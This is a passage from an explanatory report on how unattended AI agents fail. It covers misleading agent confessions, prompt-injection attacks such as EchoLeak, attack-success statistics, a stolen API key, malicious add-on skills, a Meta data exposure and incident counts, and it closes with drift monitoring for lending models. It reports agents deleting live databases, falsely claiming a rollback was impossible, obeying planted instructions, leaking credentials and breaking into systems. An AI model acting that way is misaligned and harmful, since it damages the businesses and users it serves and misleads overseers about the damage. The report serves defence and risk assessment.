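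The caution is justified because a language model asked to explain a deletion generates a likely reply from the text in its context, which may include the earlier commands, the error messages and the rules. It has no record of the computation that selected the deletion. A different model given the same transcript could write an equally convincing confession to a deletion it never made.

The way someone questions an agent after a failure also influences its explanation. In the text that models learn from, an angry question after a disaster is often followed by an apology, which usually includes a reason. Lemkin's agent said it had panicked, a familiar human excuse. A log can show that an agent ran a command after an empty result, but not whether it panicked.

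In the PocketOS confession, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. But it had deleted the volume through Railway's API, without using Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though the deletion arguably went against its purpose. An agent that was carefully reporting its reasons would probably have mentioned the difference.

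Other parts of the confession are easy to check, because logs can show which files the agent opened, which token it used, whether it looked up Railway's documentation and whether anyone asked it to delete a volume. If the logs match the confession, the confession adds little to them as evidence. But no log can confirm the claim that the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent may instead have chosen the wrong volume, or produced the command without taking the two environments into account.

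Text an agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, because the outcome and the angry question could not have influenced it. Even then, a stated plan may leave out what led the model to its choice.

An agent's statements about the damage deserve the same suspicion. Lemkin's agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

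## How does an unattended AI system expose data and systems?

Exposure means that people can read data or use systems they have no right to. It is often harder to notice than deletion. The deletion of PocketOS's database could not stay hidden, because car rental businesses needed the bookings in it. If someone had copied the database instead, the bookings would still have been there, and the businesses might never have found out. A backup can't reverse exposure, because people who have read the data will still know it.

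Outsiders can plant instructions in text that an agent reads, steal the credentials it uses, or offer it a harmful add-on. An agent can also expose a company's data to the wrong people with no outsider involved.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that reports the model's safety tests, gives the example of a user who asks an agent only to summarize an email, which contains hidden instructions to send out recent internal messages.

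The weakness arises because the software around a language model joins the company's instructions, the user's request and any documents the agent has opened into one stream of text before each step. The model generates its next step from the whole stream. It receives the words "send me the price list" in the same form whether the company, the user or a stranger wrote them.

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved. If a website pastes a customer's name into a database command, someone can type a command in place of a name, and the database may run it. Modern programs send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model receives its instructions and outside text in the same input. Developers can label outside text and train the model to ignore orders inside it, but the labels are also text, and training only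 makes the model less likely to obey. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Anthropic points out that a single piece of text planted on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page, so an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

### A dangerous combination of access

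Suppose the online shop lets an AI assistant run its office mailbox. The assistant reads incoming mail, looks up answers in old messages and shared files, and sends replies without anyone's approval. One night it receives an email that looks like a supplier's question but includes an instruction for the assistant to attach the shop's customer list. If the assistant complies, the sender has the list before the staff arrive. The reply is saved in the sent folder, but the staff have no reason to check it.

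The theft requires access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out, a combination the programmer Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this particular theft. An assistant that could not open the customer list could not send it. If it read mail only from colleagues, the stranger's message would not reach it unless a colleague forwarded it. If it could only write drafts, the list would not get out until a person sent the draft.

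Each restriction also removes part of what the shop wanted. An assistant that ignores outside mail is not much use to a business with customers. The shop might also create the combination unintentionally, because each change looks reasonable on its own. For example, it might let the assistant search files in March and send replies in June.

An AI assistant that can't send messages may still be able to leak data, because requesting a web page or a picture sends some information to whoever runs the site. Limiting the assistant to approved destinations doesn't always prevent leaks. According to SuperAlign, security researchers at PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, send private data out through a service that its security settings allowed.

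An assistant that cannot send data outside the company can still do damage inside it. If it can issue refunds or delete files, an attacker only needs to get it to read text containing malicious instructions. Willison's combination describes the conditions for stealing data, so a company that avoids it can still be exposed to other attacks.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal company data by sending a single email. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, is called "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything.

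Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several of Microsoft's defenses against such attacks in turn, including a classifier for recognizing prompt injections and a filter for links. The defenses probably stopped cruder attempts, but they did not remove the underlying problem, which was that Copilot read outsiders' emails and private documents together and had a way to send information out.

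Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, the text the assistant was working from. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May. Customers used a vulnerable product for about four months in between, and most had no way of knowing. Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft classified the vulnerability as critical.

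There is no documented case of harm to a customer. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its type, but it was a demonstration of data theft from a real product. Willison had already seen simpler versions of the same attack in a dozen other products, so the weakness was not unique to Microsoft.

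### How often do planted instructions succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 leading models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

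Gray Swan, the AI security company that ran the competition, counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. This rule makes sense when a person is watching the agent, but it is too strict for an unattended agent, because an attack that leaves obvious traces still works if nobody looks at them.

A success rate per attempt also understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying, so many newer tests measure how often at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. Anthropic's system card gives these figures for Claude Opus 5 and some of its competitors, and VentureBeat reported them for the older Claude Opus 4.6. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the newest independent results, which Gray Swan published in December 2026.

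| Model and task | Attempts | Extra defenses | At least one success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer screen | 200 | None | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer screen | 200 | Anthropic's safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, using a computer screen | 200 | None | 1 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, programming | 200 | None | 13 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
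| Claude Opus 5, programming | 200 | Scan of incoming text | 4 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 10 | None | 11 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 10 | Scan of incoming text and block on dangerous actions | 0 of 129 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 15 | None | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 15 | Whatever OpenAI's public service includes | 20.0% | Anthropic |
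| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not specified | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Not specified | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The Claude results are for models that reason at length before acting. Most rows come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but the computer-screen results probably can. The percentages for Opus 4.6 equal 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests Anthropic used the same number of scenarios. If they were also the same scenarios, the number an attacker could break without extra defenses fell from 11 to 1 in less than six months.

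Added defenses reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios in programming and browsing. In the browsing test, an attack has to get past one defense that scans text before the model acts on it and another that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the computer-screen test, scanning cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 0.54% to 0.25%, but one of the 14 scenarios remained vulnerable.

Successful attacks tend to cluster in particular scenarios. In the programming test without extra defenses, 0.56% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, 200 attempts would have broken

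1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

of the scenarios, but they broke only 33%. Some setups therefore resist almost everything while others are fairly easy to break. An average rate can't show a company which kind it has, so it needs to test its own agent with its own tools and data.

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't prove that a system is safe. If 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), a commissioned test of Anthropic's programming agent found an attack success rate of 0.00%, but a researcher with a targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. Anthropic warns that tests based on a fixed set of known attacks can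 give a false sense of security.

In one respect, some of Anthropic's tests are harsher than real attacks, because the attacker can practice on the same scenarios and try each one many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the company has set up its agent and risks discovery with every failed attempt. That risk protects the company less when the agent runs unattended, because someone has to notice the failures.

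Some models are much easier to compromise than others. Within 15 attacks, Gray Swan's testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. Open models, which a company can download and run on its own computers, were generally more vulnerable. A company that runs one may have to add defenses that the model's developer would otherwise provide. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores harder to inflate.

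In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. The gap between this result and a rate of about 2% probably comes more from the choice of attacks and the definition of failure than from differences between the models. The testers also have different commercial interests, since Cohen and Segal published through Alice, a company that sells AI security, while Anthropic sells the model it tested.

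An attack that rarely works can still expose many companies. If an attacker sent one planted email to each of 10,000 companies and 0.2% of the emails worked, which was the success rate of a single attack against Claude Opus 5 in the mixed tasks, about 20 companies would lose data. The real number could be far from 20, because companies with the same product and settings would tend to resist or fail together.

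### METR: a stolen key and $600,000 of credits

An attacker does not need planted text if the agent is open to the public. In March 2026, an attacker stole a key this way from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do (METR, 2026).

One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web dashboard that required a Google sign-in. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the dashboard, meaning that an AI wrote the code from plain-language requests. A fault in the code silently switched off the sign-in check. Engineers say that a system "fails open" when a fault lets everyone in. If the dashboard had failed closed, locking everyone out, the researcher would have noticed immediately. Instead, it kept working normally for the researcher while it was open to the whole internet for several days.

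The attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to access AI models, and the agent gave it. An agent can reveal anything it can read, so a password it can see stays secret only if the model doesn't disclose it. Software can avoid this by storing the key where the agent can't read it and adding the key to each request after the model has written the request.

The attacker also set up persistent access to the server and used the stolen key for three weeks. METR estimates that the credits used were worth about $600,000, or roughly $20 a minute. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose that much money and the developer presumably bore the computing cost.

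METR's normal work helped hide the theft, because staff were used to tests that use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange error messages. Not all staff could see on the usage dashboard which requests the developer had rejected for exceeding a limit. METR also received no bill that might have attracted attention, whereas the operator of the agent on the DN42 network got a credit card charge after a day. METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key.

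The key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. METR believes that the attacker got nothing confidential. This narrow access limited the damage to wasted credits, although nothing capped how many the attacker could use. Once METR traced the usage to the server, it withdrew the researcher's access and replaced the credentials. It now reviews applications before researchers put them online and has added spending alerts where it can.

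In May, attackers used AI agents heavily to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database function through a public web page. A bug made unpublished test results accessible, and the database also contained some sensitive model data that should not have been there. An independent researcher found and reported the problem. The attackers had tried the function in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. As attackers automate their searches, companies can rely less on a mistake going unnoticed for a few days.

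### OpenClaw: add-ons with the agent's powers

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people use as a personal and professional assistant. Users can extend it with "skills", add-ons from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious, according to SC Media. All but six of the malicious skills seemed to belong to one campaign.

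ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 malicious skills that researchers found between January 27 and February 1. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading programs or social media managers, and their convincing documentation tricked people into installing password-stealing software. The security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analyzed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. The two groups examined different sets of skills, but both found that more than one in ten were malicious.

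A malicious add-on, or "skill", is especially dangerous in an agent because, according to Unit 42, nothing separates it from the agent's authority over files, stored passwords and logged-in accounts. A phone normally asks its owner before a new app can use the camera or read the contacts. Ordinary malware often has to break through a technical barrier, but a malicious skill can give the model written instructions, which the agent then follows using permissions its owner granted for other purposes. The activity log may show only the company's own agent opening files it has always been able to open.

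OpenClaw agents can also install skills themselves. A cautious employee might be suspicious of documentation that asks for an unusual download, but if the agent selects and installs the skill overnight, no employee reads the documentation. The skill's instructions then enter the same stream of text as the company's own, so the result resembles a prompt injection that the agent retrieved itself.

These counts show how many skills were on offer, but not how many people or companies installed them or what they lost. One group or a few people made the 335 skills in the main campaign, so the 12% figure is better evidence of how easily someone could flood a new marketplace than of how many add-on authors are criminals.

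### Meta: an exposure without an attacker

An agent can cause a security incident without instructions from an outsider. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation by METR (2026). An incident at Meta in March 2026 involved a far more ordinary use of AI.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a data exposure at Meta that began with an engineer's technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyze the question, and the agent responded without permission. An employee followed its incorrect advice, which gave engineers access to large amounts of company and user data they were not authorized to see.

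The exposure lasted "over two hours" according to ITPro, but "almost two hours" according to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. Both rely on earlier reporting by The Information. Meta confirmed the incident and rated it "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. Unlike the demonstration with Copilot, this was a real exposure, but its length doesn't show whether anyone opened the data.

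The agent's only known action was to post a forum reply. A company that ranked tool calls by risk would probably put this far below a change to access rights, but the reply led an employee who had the necessary permissions to make the dangerous change. Amazon described a similar sequence in its shop, where an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki.

Narrower permissions for the agent would therefore not have prevented the exposure. Requiring the colleague to approve each reply might have helped if the colleague had known enough to spot the error. A more dependable safeguard would check the change itself. For example, it could require a second person's approval before anyone opens user data to a large group of employees, whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old document.

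## How often do these failures happen, and what do they cost?

Nobody has yet published a reliable failure rate or average cost for AI systems that run unsupervised. The failures described so far became public because they were large, strange or embarrassing, or because someone complained. They show what can go wrong but not how often, and a company that wants an agent to issue refunds needs to know whether to expect a serious failure every month or every fifty years.

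### The missing denominator

A failure rate is a fraction:

failure rate = tasks that went wrong ÷ tasks run.

The failure rate is unknown because incident databases contain only some of the failures and nobody counts all the tasks run. Companies have no reason to report the tasks their agents complete correctly, such as routine refunds. Suppose researchers find 500 harmful failures in a year. The failure rate would be one in 100,000 if agents ran 50 million tasks that year, or one in 10 million if they ran 5 billion. If only one failure in 20 becomes public, both estimates are 20 times too low.

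Official statistics on AI use don't provide the number of AI tasks needed to calculate a failure rate. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that around 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. This figure counts a firm that drafts one letter a month with AI the same as a bank that uses AI to score every card payment. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible has a known denominator, but it isn't a failure rate because an irreversible action may be correct.

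Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026). This 55% rise is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks AI systems performed. If the number of tasks grew by more than 55%, incidents per task fell. Journalists may also have reported a larger share of the failures.

Many companies couldn't publish their own AI failure rate. In a survey by BSI, the British standards body, only 32% of businesses had a process for recording AI errors, IT Brief UK reported. BSI also certifies companies against a standard for managing AI. In a poll of 681 European professionals by the IT association ISACA, 42% were confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI failure, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could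 Shut Down*.

### What 487 records can show

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and merged multiple reports of the same event. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. One person chose the labels for the records and a second checked them all. Because the second person could see the first person's labels, the check doesn't show that two people working independently would have labeled the events alike.

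The registry separates realised harm, which a real party suffered, from weaknesses that were only demonstrated. Replit's deletion of a live database counts as realised harm, while the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot does not. A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm.

This doesn't mean that an agent has a 24% chance of doing harm. The percentage depends mostly on how many weaknesses security researchers publish, as a breakdown of all 487 records shows:

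| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to or by the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share rises because the set of records changes, not because the agents are more dangerous.

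The 92 failures without an attacker matter because many security tests don't cover them. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, involve an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could pass every case and still delete a database while trying to fix a mismatched credential.

Harm occurred in 87 of the registry's 92 accidents, but accidents probably cause harm much less often than this suggests, because an agent's mistakes usually go unreported when nobody suffers. Nearly half of the 92 involve autonomous physical machines without generative AI. The registry has 38 failures without an attacker in which a generative system itself acted, and harm occurred in 34 of them.

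The researchers disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. This could have influenced which events they looked for and how they labeled them. But they repeatedly warn readers not to use the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, which makes the registry less useful as marketing. They also left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources report them.

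### Do more autonomous agents do more harm?

At first sight, the registry seems to show that autonomy is dangerous. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants, which help with one request at a time, and in 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. Most of this difference comes from how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Assistants: realised harm | Fully autonomous systems: realised harm |
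|---|---|---|
| Attacks and failures in real use | 6 of 7 (86%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |
| Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations | 1 of 76 (1%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Researchers have published many weaknesses in assistants, but hardly any of these publications involve a victim, so the assistants' overall percentage is low. In records from real use, of which assistants have few, harm is about as common for assistants as for fully autonomous systems. This is an example of confounding, because the mix of records makes harm look more closely related to autonomy than it is. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if each group had the same mix of attacks, failures, disclosures and demonstrations, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

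The recalculation doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, they will add more accident records to the registry. The adjustment treats those extra records as just a difference in the mix of records, so it could remove a real effect along with the false one. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many tasks each kind of system ran, or compare the same agent on the same work with and without a person approving its actions.

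### What changes when an agent has more freedom

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what form failures take at different levels of autonomy. They drew their 695 incidents from two public catalogues, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and excluded research findings about undeployed systems and cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. More than half of the entries in Kumar and colleagues' registry are demonstrations, so percentages from the two collections aren't comparable.

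The researchers coded an incident as low autonomy if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent led the work and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the result. They then sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes. In one, called boundary violation, an agent goes beyond what its user understood they had delegated. In another, the user has no timely way to intervene.

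All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, so a company that keeps a person involved at every step can't rule out any of them, though some may be far rarer under close supervision. The collection can't be used to estimate how much rarer, because it doesn't record how often the systems were used either.

With more autonomy, a familiar kind of mistake can affect more people and be harder to reverse. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist in 2023, he could end the conversation by closing the window. The customers who lost access to AWS Cost Explorer couldn't do the same, because they had never dealt with the agent that reportedly took it offline. The high-autonomy incidents include harm to people who had never used the agent, actions that nobody could undo, and cases where people stopped supervising a system while it still seemed to work well.

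Wang and colleagues also estimated how many incidents they had missed. They checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 database entries their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, they missed about 228 in total, roughly a quarter of the relevant entries. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, so the list of modes seems more complete than the list of incidents.

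The databases themselves miss many incidents. In a small comparison of entries with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20, the AI Incident Database had 16, and only six appeared in both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches in a similar way. AIAAIC contains six of the other database's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If it contains the same share of all such incidents, the total is

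20 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 53,

although the two databases together list only 30. The true number is probably higher, since a famous incident is likely to enter both databases, which makes each look more complete than it is. The method also can't estimate how many failures companies kept to themselves.

### A vendor's count

A count from Cyera, a data security company, looks more directly relevant to businesses. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) identified 344 reports relevant to companies among 7,246 public reports of AI incidents. They write that in 188 of the 344, an AI system did damage without any attacker. They sorted the reports with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, followed by manual review.

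The incident totals are inconsistent. The text gives 19 incidents of financial harm, while the chart gives 10. For deletion and destruction of code, the text gives 65 and the chart 69. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but that would not explain why the same category has two different totals.

Halamish and Tokarev also found that reports rose sharply from December 2025, which they attribute to companies giving coding agents more freedom. They may be right, but growth in the number of people using such agents and in the attention paid to their mistakes could also explain the rise. They judge that five recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but they did not test the controls.

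The incidents are more useful as examples than as a count. The text and the chart disagree on totals, but in both, deletion by coding agents is the largest group of damaging incidents. Halamish and Tokarev reasonably warn that failures that leave no trace are almost certainly undercounted. People notice a deleted database within hours, but an agent that fills a customer table with invented addresses may never be counted.

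### Where the "64% lost over $1 million" figure comes from

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi write that 64% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue lost over $1 million to "AI system failures" in 2025. They attribute the figure to a March 2026 survey by the consulting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, but it appears to come from an earlier EY survey that measured something much broader than such failures.

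EY (2025) published an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, in 21 countries. All of them had some responsibility for AI. According to EY, 99% of the companies had lost money from "AI-related risks", and 64% had lost more than $1 million. The most common risks were breaking AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes the sustainability risk among the 100 British companies surveyed as high energy use.

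A company could therefore count toward the 64% because it spent money on a compliance problem or used too much electricity, even if its AI systems never took a wrong action. Such a broad definition would help explain why almost every company reported a loss. EY's press release does not give the wording of the question, so readers can't tell what executives were asked to include.

The average loss in EY's survey was $4.4 million, which EY calls a conservative estimate. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* puts the total at $4.3 billion, which is the average multiplied by the 975 respondents. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) gives $4.4 billion. Few executives would have exact records of losses from AI, so these numbers probably rest largely on personal estimates.

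EY also reports that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to see revenue growth improve. The monitoring may have caused the difference, or well-run companies may be better at both monitoring AI and increasing revenue growth. EY sells advice and software for managing AI risks, so it benefits if executives believe that the losses are large and that monitoring pays for itself.

### Did agents go "rogue" at half of UK companies?

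In July 2026, Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku. In the UK, 53% said an AI agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries (Wprost, *AI-Agent sprawl*). Cawley (2026) also reported on the survey in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. Wprost points out that Dataiku sells tools for managing AI, so the findings suit its business.

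Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* describes an agent that has "gone rogue" as one that violated "business intent, policy or expectations" while still operating within its technical parameters. That could include incidents less dramatic than the term suggests, such as an agent offering an unusually generous discount. Overall, 48% of CIOs said their company caught the incident before it affected customers, finances, compliance or operations, while 31% reported an actual effect.

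The UK result may also rest on fewer than 100 people. Dataiku's previous CIO survey included 75 people from the UK, according to IT Brief New Zealand. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 53% would be about 11 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap between 53% and 31%. But British CIOs may have been better at noticing failures or more willing to admit them.

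The survey counts companies rather than tasks, so a company with 500 agents and one failure counts the same as a company whose only agent fails every week. Of the eight countries, the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of CIOs reporting more than 500 agents in live use (15%) but the lowest share reporting an incident with an actual effect (18%). The Emirati companies may have safer agents, or they may overlook more of the damage.

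### A less commercial survey

The least commercial survey in this area measures cyberattacks and is commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) includes the main survey questions. About 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack, most commonly phishing, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026).

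| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 975 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Losses from "AI-related risks" | 64% lost over $1 million | Consulting |
| Dataiku, reported by Gulf News | 685 CIOs in eight countries | An agent's violation of intent, policy or expectations, with an actual effect | 31% | AI software |
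| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses | A cyber breach or attack | 43% | None |

The official figure can't be used to check the other two, because it counts cyberattacks, which don't include errors such as an agent refunding the wrong customer. Like the official survey, a better survey of AI failures would need a sponsor with nothing to sell, a sample that includes ordinary businesses as well as very large ones, and published questions. DSIT has already interviewed 3,500 businesses by telephone about their use of AI for its *AI Adoption Research*, so it could ask a similar sample about failures.

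Kroll (2026), which sells advice on financial and security risks, found in its own survey that 27% of organisations had costs above $1 million from AI-related security incidents, far below EY's 64%. The results could both be accurate, because Kroll counted only security incidents and the two companies surveyed different organisations. Neither figure measures what companies lose when an AI system takes a wrong action.

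### What one company can measure

A company can work out a failure rate for its own system because it knows how many tasks the system ran. The online shop's refund program, for example, pays 40 refunds an hour, or 28,800 in a 30-day month. Suppose a clerk checks a random sample of 1,000 and finds four wrong. The estimated failure rate is 0.4%, or about 115 wrong refunds a month. With so few errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 45 to nearly 300.

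The clerk has to choose the refunds at random. If she checks only those that customers complain about, she will miss most overpayments, since few customers complain about receiving too much. She also needs to compare each refund with the original order, because an agent that selected the wrong order may have left a record that shows no error.

A sample like this gives little information about rare disasters. If one task in 100,000 destroys something important, a sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of including one. Yet such a failure may account for most of the total cost. If 999 companies each lost $10,000 in a year and one lost $460 million, as Knight did, the average loss would be about $470,000. A company that set aside that average would have far more than it needed in an ordinary year, but still far too little to cover the disaster.

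## What monitoring shows early that a predictive model is failing?

A company can measure a predictive model's accuracy only after it learns the actual outcomes, and by then the model may have made thousands of wrong decisions. A bank may have to wait 12 months to compare predicted loan defaults with real ones, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Until then, it has to rely on indirect signs, such as gaps in the data, unusual applicants or a jump in approvals. The earliest signs tend to be the weakest evidence that the model is making mistakes.

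For a lender, they arrive roughly in this order:

| Sign | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Seconds to hours | Find broken data, not real changes in risk |
| Input drift | Hours to days | Often harmless |
| Changes in the model's outputs | Hours to days | Opposite changes can cancel out |
| Estimated accuracy | Days to weeks | Depends on an assumption that may be false |
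| True accuracy | A month for missed payments, a year for defaults | Late, and covers only approved loans |
| Business results | Months to years | Mixes the model's mistakes with other causes |

### Data checks

A data check tests whether the information going into a model is complete and plausible. Software can run the check on every application before the model scores it, so the check can catch a fault before the first wrong decision. Typical checks cover missing fields, impossible values such as a negative income, the number of records received and the age of the newest one.

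Checks on single values would not catch the failed credit bureau connection that set everyone's debts to zero, because zero is a valid amount. Checking the pattern of values works better. If 8% of applicants normally have no debts, the chance that any given five in a row have none is about three in a million, so the software could hold all further applications after five in a row with no debts. It could also compare each day's median income with last month's, which would reveal a switch from yearly to monthly figures.

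Data checks should come before any measurement of drift, because a broken feed also changes the distribution of the data and may be mistaken for a change in customers. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tested drift detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace, and recommends checking the source table first.

### Input drift and the population stability index

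Input drift is a change in the mix of cases a model receives. Banks commonly measure it with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides a value such as income into groups, or bins, and calculates

PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p),

where p is a bin's share of applicants when the bank built the model, q is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If no share has changed, the PSI is zero.

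Suppose the lender chose four income bins that each held 25% of applicants, and a year later they hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

| Income bin | Share then (p) | Share now (q) | (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

Growth and shrinkage both raise the index, so they can't cancel each other out. The highest and lowest bins both changed by 15 percentage points, but the highest contributes almost twice as much because the index depends partly on the ratio between a bin's shares before and after the change.

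By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The example counts as a small change, even though people in the lowest bin now make up two-fifths of applicants instead of a quarter. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose another measure, based on effect sizes, which also comes to 0.23 for these shares. But their recommended limit is 0.1, so by that measure the change is clearly significant. Rules of thumb like these are hard to justify statistically, and a lender would do better to set its limits based on what a wrong score costs.

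The meaning of a PSI also depends on the number of applicants. If the population hasn't changed and the original sample was large, chance alone produces an average PSI of about

(number of bins − 1) ÷ number of current applicants.

With ten bins, that is 0.1 for 90 applicants but only 0.001 for 9,000, so a small branch could get frequent false warnings. The index also becomes infinite if a bin has applicants in one period but none in the other.

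Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because in a large sample they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The commonly used Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But few banks would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

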